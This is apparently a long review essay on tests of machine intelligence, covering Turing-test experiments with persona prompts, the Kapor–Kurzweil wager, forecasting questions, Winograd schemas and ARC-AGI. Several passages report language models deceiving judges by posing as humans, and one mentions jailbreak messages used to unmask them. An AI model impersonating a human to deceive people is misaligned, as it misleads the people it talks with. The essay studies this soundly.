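Jones and Bergen largely accept this. They say the test measures humanlikeness, and suggest that in 1950 intelligence may have looked like the main obstacle to seeming human. Computers have since become good at arithmetic and chess, so people look for other signs of humanity. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen as saying that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, and that these traits "aren't the kinds of math and logic problem-solving intelligence" Turing probably had in mind.

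### Is the persona prompt cheating?

If the test measures how well a system can imitate a person, the persona prompt is ordinary elicitation, and leaving it out would underestimate the system. In a test of intelligence, the same prompt changes scores for reasons unrelated to intelligence, a problem called construct-irrelevant variance. The prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36% to 73%, although an instruction to use slang does not add to its knowledge of chemistry, for example.

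Jones and Bergen argue that the prompt does not undermine the pass. Every AI system, including ELIZA, needs instructions of some kind, and a language model without any would fail trivially, by admitting to being an AI. Developers could also train the persona into a model so that it needed no prompt. These are good arguments that the system as a whole passed.

They also argue that simple tricks can't be the whole explanation, because in every game the machine has to seem more human than a real person. This argument is less convincing. The real person had about four messages to make an impression, and the judge was relying on a stereotype, so a machine could win by using a trick that fit the stereotype better than the person did.

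The need for a prompt seemed to show one limitation. GPT-4.5 was told in the basic prompt that it was in a Turing test, but it still didn't adopt a style that would win. Bergen thought the models could appear human but were perhaps not so able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

A Finnish experiment in May 2026 suggests that this limitation did not last long. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their planned test to GPT-5.2 and asked it to write the prompt. It produced a similar character: a Finn aged 18 to 35 who types casually, forgets details, sometimes dodges questions and avoids sounding too balanced or too friendly. The researchers had predicted that the model would fail, since it had presumably seen far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But judges made the right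 final choice in only 17 of 36 games and the wrong one in 16, with three undecided.

With only 36 games, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 63%, and there was no ELIZA for comparison to show that they could spot a weak imitation. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that it could match it. Still, the judges were applying a definite but outdated theory of what machines can't do, rather than just guessing. In 23 of their assessments they cited colloquial Finnish, always as a sign that the writer was human, and they were right twice.

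### A stricter test with the opposite result

Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues reported almost the reverse in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (2025). Judges at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand questioned a person and GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4.5, with no time limit. They identified the machine correctly in 36 of 37 games, after about 14 minutes on average. Restrepo Echavarría's three-party test of ChatGPT-4, also published in 2025, had a similar outcome. Jones and Bergen put the detection rate in both studies above 90%.

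Temtsin and colleagues also measured the pass mark that Turing described, which other experimenters have generally replaced with a round number. They ran 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman. Judges identified him in 16 games (43%) and were wrong in the other 21 (57%). This is not significantly different from chance, so 50% is a reasonable substitute for Turing's comparison. In the fifteen-minute games, judges were wrong 59% of the time with GPT-5 and 56% with LLaMa. The participants and rules were different, so the close match may be a coincidence, but by Turing's own standard both models did about as well as the men.

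Temtsin and colleagues attribute GPT-4-Turbo's poor performance to the unlimited time, and they criticise the five-minute limit as a misreading of Turing. Their data give this explanation little support, because the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. That isn't decisive, though, because judges could stop as soon as they felt sure. For tests that use chance as the pass mark, they recommend a limit of between 14 and 23 minutes. Jones and Bergen's replication used a limit in that range, and the models passed.

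The prompt and the model look like better explanations. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to "answer in formal language" while frequently making grammatical errors, which is nearly the opposite of the slangy persona. Jones and Bergen's judges caught GPT-4o, without a persona, in 79% of games that lasted no more than five minutes, so judges didn't need long to catch a model of roughly that generation without one. The Finnish games had no time limit, and GPT-5.2 still passed. Settling the question would require testing one model with both prompts and no time limit.

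In a two-party study from 2024, Jones and Bergen's team had GPT-4 play a young person who was concise, didn't take the game very seriously, used slang and made occasional spelling mistakes. Judges took it for human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for real people. Temtsin and colleagues also objected to this persona, which they said strongly resembled Eugene Goostman, and suspected that social engineering explained the result.

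This is partly right, since both characters lower a judge's expectations. But Eugene's age and nationality excused the failures of a program that couldn't add two marbles to two. The bored student mainly excuses short answers, and the model playing him can easily do that addition.

### Differences that judges miss

When people can't tell a machine's writing from a person's, either the two don't differ in any useful way or the people are overlooking the difference. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by using machines as judges too.

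Researchers collected written answers to questions about short stories involving things like irony and deception. More than 3,800 people each saw one answer from a person and one from GPT-4 or GPT-5, and had to say which was which. The researchers scored their sensitivity to the difference on a scale where zero means guessing. When the task was to find the human's answer, people scored 1.10 against GPT-4 but only 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.01 on the same task.

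A simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typos could distinguish GPT-5's answers from human ones with about 93% accuracy. People still paid attention to length, which had helped them identify GPT-4 but no longer helped with GPT-5.

These were single written answers, not live chats, and nobody had asked GPT-5 to imitate a person, so the experiment can't show how easily a machine would have caught GPT-4.5 in character. It does show that a model can pass with human judges even when large, measurable differences remain, so the judges' failure to notice a difference doesn't mean there was none. It also suggests that results may change as people learn, since people who often used chatbots relied on better clues when looking for the AI's answer. In Jones and Bergen's studies, however, frequent chatbot use made no consistent difference to accuracy.

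### Ordinary judges and hostile ones

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport argues in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that there are only various Turing-like tests, so it is a mistake to ask whether LLMs have passed "the" Turing test. He thinks it is better to ask whether a system consistently passes many of these tests with many judges.

Rapaport distinguishes "credulous" judges, who are ordinary people having a friendly conversation, from "incredulous" ones, who are experts probing for the features that experts consider part of intelligence. On this account, LLMs have convinced the credulous public but not, in general, the incredulous experts. Jones and Bergen's judges fall in between. They knew that one of the players was a machine and were trying to identify it, but most of them tried to do so by chatting.

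Hostile questioning may work better. Judges were most accurate when they typed something bizarre, such as random keystrokes, or tried a "jailbreak", a message designed to override a model's instructions. The 1991 Loebner rules had forbidden gibberish. Jones and Bergen caution that few judges tried these methods, and that those who did may have been better judges to begin with.

It is unclear whether real experts could tell the models from humans. Participants who said they knew a lot about LLMs did no better than the rest, but many people who say that are not experts. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting specialists in AI or psychology, offering judges incentives, and letting them practise with feedback. Any of these changes could make the models fail, so the current passes apply only to untrained judges with little reason to try hard.

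Rapaport also defends a more radical idea, that whether a system is intelligent depends on whether people judge it to be, regardless of how it produces its output. He compares this to a television cooking contest, where the winner is whoever the judges liked best and there is no independent standard of cooking ability.

This is close to Turing's own attitude, but it doesn't help much with the three-party results. The judges in those experiments had to say who was human, not assess anyone's intelligence, and some of them chose ELIZA because it was rude. Even if intelligence depends on how judges respond, choosing ELIZA for its rudeness wasn't a response to its intelligence.

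### Standing in for a person

Jones and Bergen prefer to read the test as a measure of substitutability, which is whether a system can take a real person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing. They also think it directly measures one kind of deception. "The Turing test is a game about lying for the models," Jones told UC San Diego, adding that they seem to be very good at it.

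The results support this reading far better than they support any claim about intelligence. Judges texting with a stranger are doing nearly what people do when they text strangers online, so applying the results outside the test takes little extrapolation. In some ways the test is harder for the machine than a real conversation. The judges were looking for an AI and had a real person for comparison, whereas someone who gets a friendly message on a dating site usually has neither advantage. The need for a persona prompt is not much of an obstacle, because anyone who wants to deceive people can write one or, going by the Finnish experiment, ask a model to do it.

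The evidence covers fairly short text conversations between strangers with little at stake. It doesn't show that a model could pass as human for months, impersonate a particular person to someone who knows them well, or get people to do what it asked. Bergen worries about bots that persuade people to give up their social security numbers or vote for a party, but the judges only had to decide who was human, which requires much less trust. Jones and Bergen suggest that games lasting an hour or several hours would better show how well models could carry out a long-running fraud.

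## Wagers and forecasting questions that fix a stricter test in advance

Long before anyone ran the five-minute games, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a Turing test with two-hour interviews by 2029. Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet that none would, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the wager. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

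Kurzweil thought a pass would demonstrate human-level intelligence, and expected research on the brain to make one possible. Kapor thought a computer would fail because it lacks the bodily and emotional experience behind human conversation. In his view, most of that experience is never written down, so a computer could not pass just by reading books. So they disagreed mainly about whether a computer would pass, and less about what a pass would show.

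### The rules of the wager

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the procedure. Each trial has three judges and four candidates: one computer and three people, known as foils. Every judge interviews every candidate for two hours by text message, which comes to 24 hours of interviews. The judges then mark each candidate as human or machine, and rank the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer has to meet two conditions:

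- At least two of the three judges marked it as human.
- Its median rank is at least as high as the median ranks of two or more foils.

A committee of three picks the judges and foils. Each bettor serves on it or names someone to serve, and those two members choose the third. The foils must be strangers to the judges, and nobody who counts as a human under the rules may use a computer to boost their intelligence, so a foil can't get help from a chatbot. Candidates may invent their life stories, so a persona like Eugene Goostman's would be allowed, but the candidate would have to keep it up for two hours with each judge.

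The ranking condition is harder to meet. A judge who knows that there is exactly one machine will presumably identify the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine. If two judges rank the computer last, its median rank is 1 and every foil's median is higher, so it also fails the ranking condition. Any computer that meets the ranking condition should therefore also have convinced two judges that it is human.

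Even a perfect imitator would often fail. If the judges can't tell the candidates apart and rank them at random, the computer has a 9 in 16 chance (about 56%) of meeting the ranking condition. This is slightly better than even because ties count in its favour.

A session consists of at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to win. Over three trials, a perfect imitator would win at least one about 92% of the time, at least two about 59% of the time, and all three about 18% of the time. The committee would have to decide which of these counts as a pass, and that decision could easily settle the bet.

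As of December 2026 the wager is still open, and there is no public record of a session or a date for one. Kurzweil, any committee member or the foundation can call a session early and choose the computer, though Kurzweil or a committee member would have to secure the funding. The rules provide for a final session in 2029, and Kurzweil has until the end of that year to win.

### Forecasts of a long test

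In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of Metaculus, a website where people forecast events under written criteria, whether Kurzweil's side would win the wager. In October 2025, the 525 forecasters put the chance at 85%.

A separate question, Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), sets a stricter standard. "Long" means at least two hours, and "informed" means that the judges and human players are experts on AI and how it fails. Manifold's *AGI When?*, a prediction market on a similar test, quotes the definition of "adversarial", which is that the judges try their best to unmask the machine and the human players to show that they are human. In October 2025 the median forecast for a pass was 10 May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033.

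The two forecasts are compatible because the wager doesn't require expert judges and its schedule includes a session, whereas somebody would have to choose to organise the stricter test. Both figures are over a year old, though, and predate the publication of the fifteen-minute games that two language models passed.

### A bundle of tests for "weakly general AI"

Another Metaculus question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* by Anthony (2020), asks when a single system will pass four tests, only one of which involves imitation. A typical college-educated person should find all four easy.

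| Component | Pass mark | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Disputed |
| Common sense | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about ambiguous pronouns | Widely counted as met |
| Mathematics | 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages | Widely counted as met |
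| Video game | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No public demonstration |

The system must also be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam question or describe what is happening in the game. This requirement stops a developer from bundling four specialised programs together and presenting them as a general system.

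In February 2026, according to Blockchain News, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick counted every component except the Atari game as done. gentic.news' *The Threshold of Weak AGI* reports that he credited GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. Others would dispute that the conversation component is done. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this component is the hardest of the four because it is the only one in which somebody is trying to make the system fail. It is not clear that passing with untrained judges who make small talk is enough.

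A bundle of tests is complete only when a system passes all of them, so one neglected test can hold up the whole question. *Montezuma's Revenge* was a sensible choice in 2020 because it was notoriously hard for programs that learn from rewards. The player earns almost nothing until they have made a long series of correct moves. Developers have since moved on to other problems and have little reason to return to a 1984 game to settle a forecasting question. It is also unclear from the wording whether a language model that read a walkthrough before playing would count as having learned the game in under 100 hours.

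*Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, an essay on an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, argues that the question has seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and the Atari-playing program Agent57 appeared. That goes too far, because those were separate systems and neither could do the other's tasks. The claim is much more reasonable for recent models.

The forecasts also suggest that the question has become a poorer measure of the capability. Metaculus has a harder question on "general AI", which includes a two-hour adversarial Turing test using more than text. The table compares the median forecasts.

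| Forecast made in | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | February 2033 |
| Late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

Between October 2025 and June 2026, Metaculus's forecast for the harder milestone moved four months earlier, while its forecast for the easier one moved eight months later. This would be strange if forecasters were considering only capabilities, but it would make sense if many were also guessing when somebody would attempt the Atari game. The shifts are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty, so this is only a hint, and by late October Metaculus showed both dates moving closer.

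Metaculus's median forecast for human-like AI had fallen from 2050 in early 2020 to January 2026 by the time The Decoder published *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human like AI by 2026*. That month passed with the question still open, which could mean that the forecasters overestimated AI or that they underestimated how long the formal steps for resolving the question would take.

### Failing for the wrong reason

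A judge with two hours has time to notice that a candidate knows Finnish tax law, medieval Korean poetry and organic chemistry, and answers questions about all three in a second. The judge would correctly identify it as a machine, and it would fail the test because it was too capable, or at least because it didn't hide its abilities.

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French agreed with Turing that anything that passed the test would be intelligent, but argued that the test was so hard that it was almost useless.

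French imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they can't distinguish it from a seagull on radar. Bullets and soap bubbles fail, as they should, but so do helicopters, jets and bats, because passing requires flying like a local seagull.

The equivalent of the radar screen is what French called a subcognitive question, whose answer depends on unconscious associations. Before the test, the interrogator asks a group of people to rate, from 0 to 10, how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most will dislike "Flugblogs" and find "Flugly" rather sweet, because it brings "snugly" and "cuddly" to mind. The interrogator then puts the same questions to both candidates and picks the one whose ratings are closer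 to the group's average.

French thought a machine would need to have lived a human life to answer these questions correctly. Even a person with eyes on their knees could be identified by their answers, because experiences such as riding bicycles and wearing long trousers would give them different associations, although nobody thinks intelligence depends on where the eyes are. Banning such questions wouldn't help, since questions about analogies, jokes or poetry depend on the same associations. Ten years later, French (2000) still considered the test "already too hard and too anthropocentric".

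French assumed that programmers would have to enter the associations by hand, or that the machine would have to live among people. Language models pick up a great many of them from text, including how people react to silly names. This weakens part of French's argument, and also Kapor's case, which relied on similar limits to book learning. The small talk in the five-minute games hardly tested how close a model's ratings would come to the human average over a hundred such questions. French's main point doesn't depend on the answer, because a system could have quite different associations from ours and still be extremely intelligent.

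A model could also fail the test because of its training, since many AI companies train their models to admit to being AI. One commenter on Manifold predicted that nobody would train a model to lie as much as the wager requires, which "pretty much guarantees" that Kurzweil loses under the letter of the rules. That seems too confident, because a persona prompt was enough to get GPT-4.5 through the five-minute games, and whoever calls a session can choose which computer to enter. But keeping up a false identity for two hours is harder, and if a model failed because it refused to lie, the result would not measure its intelligence.

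### Sufficient and necessary signs

The standard reply is that the test was only ever meant to provide a sufficient sign of intelligence, which only intelligent things show, and not a necessary one, which every intelligent thing shows. Turing offered sustained imitation as a sufficient sign and conceded that a machine might think and still fail. French's philosophers likewise tell inventors that "failing the Test proves nothing". The same Manifold commenter argues that the bias against machines is deliberate, because it removes any doubt about a pass.

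The reply works as a defence of the test's logic, but it limits what a failure can show. Suppose an observer thinks a system has a 20% chance of being intelligent. Suppose also that 20% of intelligent systems and 1% of unintelligent ones pass a strict imitation test. A pass raises the observer's estimate to about 83%, but a failure lowers it only to about 17%, because most intelligent systems also fail.

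A government that waited for a machine to pass the test before preparing for human-level AI could prepare too late, like an islander who saw no need for air defences until something flew exactly like a seagull. If the judges catch every computer up to the end of 2029, Kapor wins the wager fairly, since the bet was about impersonation, but the result would be weak evidence that machines lack human-level intelligence.

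### What advance rules can secure

Writing the rules in advance makes it harder for either side to change its standard after seeing a result. After the Eugene Goostman announcement in 2014, Long Now asked on Twitter whether it settled the bet. Kapor answered "Not at all", according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and Kurzweil agreed. The rules already required two-hour interviews, so there was little to argue about. Advance rules also make forecasts possible, because people can only give an event a useful probability if they know what would count.

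Wagers and forecasting questions can't ensure that anyone runs the test, or that the institutions it relies on survive. The Loebner contest was last held in 2019. Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) ended in March 2025 with the verdict "Ambiguous", yet the weakly general AI question still uses that medal as a standard.

The people who write the rules also can't foresee which shortcuts and handicaps future machines will have. Kurzweil and Kapor therefore allowed themselves, or the committee if either is unavailable, to amend rules that prove inconsistent, unfair, infeasible or contrary to Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence. The last ground could matter if a computer lost only because it knew too much. Kurzweil could argue that the rules had defeated their purpose, Kapor could reply that imitating a person was the purpose, and the written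 rules wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

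## Winograd schemas as a test of common sense

A test of machine intelligence doesn't have to involve passing for a person. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012), in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, proposed replacing Turing's conversation with short reading questions that any adult would find easy. Their best-known example is a pair of sentences that differ by one word:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
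- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

The word "it" means the trophy in the first sentence but the suitcase in the second. Grammar allows either noun in both sentences, so a reader has to know that an object won't fit in a container if the object is too big or the container is too small.

Levesque and colleagues called such a pair a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In Winograd's 1972 example, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one sentence, and because "they" advocated violence in the other.

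### Questions without lies or judges

Levesque and colleagues objected that a machine playing Turing's game has to lie about things like its height and its parents, and that it can use jokes to avoid questions it can't answer. Two judges may also disagree about the same transcript. A Winograd schema question has two options and one right answer, so a computer can mark it. Levesque and colleagues estimated that 50 questions would take a person about 25 minutes and would be enough to rule out guessing.

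The designers also had to deal with shortcut cues, which are features of a question that point to the right answer without the knowledge they want to test. For example, a program that always picks the noun nearest the pronoun gives the same answer to both halves of a pair, so it gets one right and the other wrong. Since the examiner shows only one half of each pair, picked at random, the program should score about 50%, no better than guessing.

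Even in paired questions, the word that changes can reveal the answer. For example, if women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, or because "they" are carcinogenic, the last word alone shows what "they" refers to. If a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" is going so fast, the association between racecars and speed is enough to pick the racecar. Levesque and colleagues told question writers to avoid both kinds of question. They wanted questions to be "Google-proof", so that statistics from a large collection of text wouldn't help much, though they noted that this assumed nobody had posted the answers online.

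Good questions turned out to be hard to write. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recall that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the questions, managed about three pairs an hour. The version most researchers used has only 273 sentences.

Some people doubted the test from the start. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would find "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" for this one puzzle without solving the problem of understanding. The language researcher Ed Hovy thought a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it, and a graduate student, Vid Kocijan, later built the first system that did much better than chance.

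### From 58% to 90% in three years

The only contest took place at an AI conference in 2016. Six programs entered, and the first round used 60 pronoun questions that lacked the paired sentences and were easier to collect. The best program got 35 right (58%). Most of the questions had two options, and someone tossing a coin on 60 two-option questions would get at least 35 right about one time in eight. The organisers awarded no prizes and didn't hold the second round, according to the contest's web page, NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*.

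Language models then raised scores. A researcher can replace "it" with "the trophy", then with "the suitcase", and see which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Fine-tuning the models, or training them further on examples of the task, raised scores again. The table gives results on the 273 sentences.

| Year | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules and web searches | 57.1% |
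| 2018 | Language model without fine-tuning | 63.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT, fine-tuned on pronoun questions | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on about 40,000 similar questions | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 without fine-tuning | 88.3% |

People scored 92.1% in one study and 96.5% in another, so whether a machine had nearly reached human level depended partly on which study was used for comparison.

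### How WinoGrande filtered out easy questions

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues reported the 2019 record in *WinoGrande* (2019), but they didn't trust it. They suspected that question writers leave cues without noticing, so they built a much larger test and used an automatic filter, AfLite, to find those cues. This approach is known as adversarial filtering.

1. Paid online workers wrote about 77,000 questions in pairs. Other workers checked them, and about 53,000 passed.
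2. The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and then discarded those.
3. RoBERTa converted each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers representing its content.
4. The researchers trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 questions, to guess the answers from these numbers. Each classifier then guessed the answers to the questions it hadn't trained on.
5. If at least 75% of the guesses about a question were right, it counted as too easy. The researchers deleted the 500 easiest and repeated the previous step, until a round turned up fewer than 500 to delete.

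The idea is that such simple classifiers can't reason about the situation in a sentence, so if they keep answering a question correctly, some pattern must reveal the answer. One deleted question said that William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak. "Very weak" and "only beginner walls" are both unflattering, so a program can link "he" to William without knowing anything about climbing.

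The filter left 12,282 questions. People got 94.0% of the test questions right, and the best model got 79.1%. The human figure is the majority vote of three workers, so it overstates how accurate a single worker was. If their mistakes were independent, three workers who were each right 85% of the time would reach 94% by majority vote.

Filtering also weakened the original defence, because it often deleted one half of a pair and kept the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the questions had no partner, but Kocijan and colleagues counted 56%. They also found that many word associations had survived, such as one between anxiety and "terrible nerves". And since the filter relied on numbers from RoBERTa, it may have made the test unusually hard for RoBERTa. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises this concern.

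The gap with people soon closed anyway. By 2021 a system that its developers had trained on several sets of common-sense questions scored 91%.

### Right answers from half a sentence

Human checkers found an obvious association in 37 of the original 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. "It" is probably the roof, because people repair roofs more often than trees.

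Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for less obvious cues by hiding parts of the sentences from a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande. In one version they removed the two nouns, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". In another they kept only the part containing the pronoun. The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, but without the information the full sentence gives about them.

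They also introduced stricter scoring, which gives a point only if the model gets both halves of a pair right. Always picking the nearest noun then scores zero, and random guessing scores 25%.

| Questions | What the model saw | Single questions (chance 50%) | Both halves right (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original schemas | Full sentences | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| Original schemas | Nouns removed | 60.7% | 40.4% |
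| Original schemas | Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| WinoGrande | Full sentences | 71.5% | 58.5% |
| WinoGrande | Nouns removed | 53.1% | 31.1% |
| WinoGrande | Only the part with the pronoun | 53.1% | 22.3% |

The results on the fragments are more damaging, because the model still solved 40% of the original pairs without the nouns. These included the trophy and suitcase pair, which Elazar and colleagues suspect it had memorised. WinoGrande's lower figures suggest that its filter removed many cues.

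The drop under paired scoring is easier to misread, because scores fall even when mistakes are random. Someone who gets 95% of single questions right, with mistakes scattered at random, would get only about 90% of pairs right. The figures for the original schemas imply that the model solved 108 of 136 pairs (79%) and, in the other 28, chose the same noun both times even though the key word had changed. That is a weakness, but 79% is still far above both chance and the score on fragments, so the cues that Elazar and colleagues found can't explain the whole result.

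Their other explanation is that the model learned the necessary facts from practice questions. One of the original schemas depends on knowing that steel is strong, and a WinoGrande training question says that steel is harder than wood. Without practice, none of the six models they tested beat chance on WinoGrande pairs. Their conclusion that the models had performed randomly goes too far, because the best one solved 58% of the original pairs without practice, and 55% once the questions with obvious associations were removed.

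### Leaked questions and reworded ones

The designers' condition about answers on the web soon stopped being met. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that one public collection of training text contains 58% of the original schemas and another contains about 30%. GPT-3's score of 88% is also hard to interpret, because its training data included some of the questions.

Gevers and colleagues tested whether models score as well when the questions are reworded. They had AI models rewrite WinoGrande questions so that the missing noun came at the end, and checked and corrected the results by hand. A model that understood the original should do about as well on the new version, but all ten of the main models they tested did worse. Accuracy for LLaMA 2 70B, the best of them, fell from 78% to 70%.

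This evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers changed the scoring along with the wording. They measured the probability the model assigned to the words after the blank on the original questions, but to the noun itself on the new ones. They think the new scoring method is better, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the new wording.

Comparing the two tests is more informative, since the scoring of both changed in the same way. On samples of 100 questions each, LLaMA 2 70B's score fell from 79% to 70% on WinoGrande's test set, whose answers are private, and from 88% to 66% on the original schemas. The larger fall would be expected if models had memorised many of the original questions. But contamination doesn't seem to explain the drop on WinoGrande. Another model's training data contained only 22 of the 1,267 questions in the public set, and the model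 did not do significantly better on those.

### The designers' own verdict

Davis and Morgenstern, two of the three people who proposed the challenge, were among those who declared it defeated in 2022. Kocijan and colleagues wrote that the test was easy for people and easy to mark, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense.

They blamed the designers' seemingly obvious assumption that a machine, like a person, would have to use common sense to work out what "it" refers to. The questions also covered too little of common sense, a problem called construct underrepresentation. For example, only one schema dealt with what people believe about other people's beliefs, and hardly any needed practical knowledge of crafts or farming.

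In 2013 several researchers suggested making programs explain their answers. The designers decided against it because they had no clear way to mark explanations. When models had to pick the correct explanation from a list in later datasets, those that had answered the question correctly often chose the wrong one. Kocijan and colleagues now favour free-form answers or interactive questioning, which would again require much of the judging that Winograd schemas had made unnecessary.

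### Newer models and harder variants

GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023 with only a few examples in its prompt. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow et al., 2025) tested several language models on 200 of the original Winograd questions and removed five bad ones after a manual check of those that at least one model got wrong. Most of the models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, missed a question in which someone stirs coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". "It" refers to the coffee, but the association between ink and pens suggests the wrong answer. Those models date from January 2025 or earlier, and one question is little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

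*Concept-Reversed Winograd Schema Challenge* (2024) builds a test around this weakness. A reversed version of the racecar example would have the school bus zoom past the racecar. Models do worse on such questions, but the test's writers kept only those that could make a language model answer wrongly, so the low scores are partly a result of that selection. Prompting models to restate the problem in abstract terms first improved their results significantly, which suggests that some of the failures came from poor elicitation.

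In *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, Porada (2025) examined a wider range of tests of whether models can tell what words refer to. Recent models did well on the standard tests but often made mistakes after slight changes that wouldn't trouble a person. Different tests also ranked the same models differently, which is hard to explain if they all measure one ability.

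### Hollow or premature?

The passes of 2019 were little evidence of common sense. RoBERTa needed about 40,000 practice questions to pass, and some of its success came from cues in the questions. Practice on WinoGrande also raised its accuracy on COPA, a test about causes and effects, from 86.4% to 90.6%, so it did learn something that carried over. By Gulliksen's rule about coaching, that counts in the test's favour. But COPA also consists of short questions with two options, so it is very different from everyday life.

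Systems also passed the test before they had the common sense its designers were looking for. Today's language models have much of it. They can explain in their own words why the trophy won't fit, and can use the same knowledge to advise someone on packing. But schema scores could not have shown when this ability arrived. The specially trained system scored 91% on WinoGrande in 2021, and GPT-4, which could do far more, scored lower two years later.

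## ARC-AGI and the two scores of one model

RoBERTa needed about 40,000 practice questions before it did well on Winograd schemas. The AI researcher François Chollet would see the need for that much practice as a reason to doubt a system's intelligence. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* equates intelligence with how efficiently a learner acquires new skills, allowing for what it already knows. A chess program that has played millions of games against itself is very skilled, but its skill at chess doesn't show how fast it would learn a game it had never seen.

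Chollet wrote a set of puzzles to measure this efficiency and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs the tests under the name ARC-AGI. AI systems have overtaken all three versions. In September 2026, one model received two scores on the third version, 62.7% and 99.9%. Which score to believe depends largely on whether a player's memory of its own reasoning is part of the test.

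### Two versions with coloured grids

An ARC-AGI-1 task consists of a few pairs of small coloured grids. In each pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, such as "fill every enclosed area with yellow". The test taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising one answer doesn't help with the next. The rules rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic ideas about things like objects and counting that people have from early childhood. A system trained on the whole internet should therefore have no advantage. The ARC Prize Foundation keeps some tasks private and bases official scores on those.

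Language models scored poorly at first, rising from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024 (Chollet, quoted in Willison 2024). Programs written specially for the puzzles did better. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best score on the private tasks rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition, short of the 85% target, and described the test as unbeaten as of 5 December. Fifteen days later, the foundation announced that OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks.

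How the model compares with people depends on which people are tested. According to the essay *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the first two people to try the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, but 1,729 online workers in a separate study averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks.

In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize promised a second version of the test in the same format that would be harder for AI but still easy for people. In April 2025, o3 scored about 3% on that version, while ordinary people averaged 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The comparison is imperfect because o3 was run on a medium setting, and the high-compute versions failed to respond or ran out of time on most tasks. But the new puzzles were only slightly harder for people, as far as different groups of people can be compared,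 so a system that had become good at picking up new rules should not have done so much worse on them.

Scores on version 2 soon rose as well. ARC Prize (2025) reported that by December 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6%. The company Poetiq had reached 54%, at about $30 per puzzle, by running Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that checked and revised its answers.

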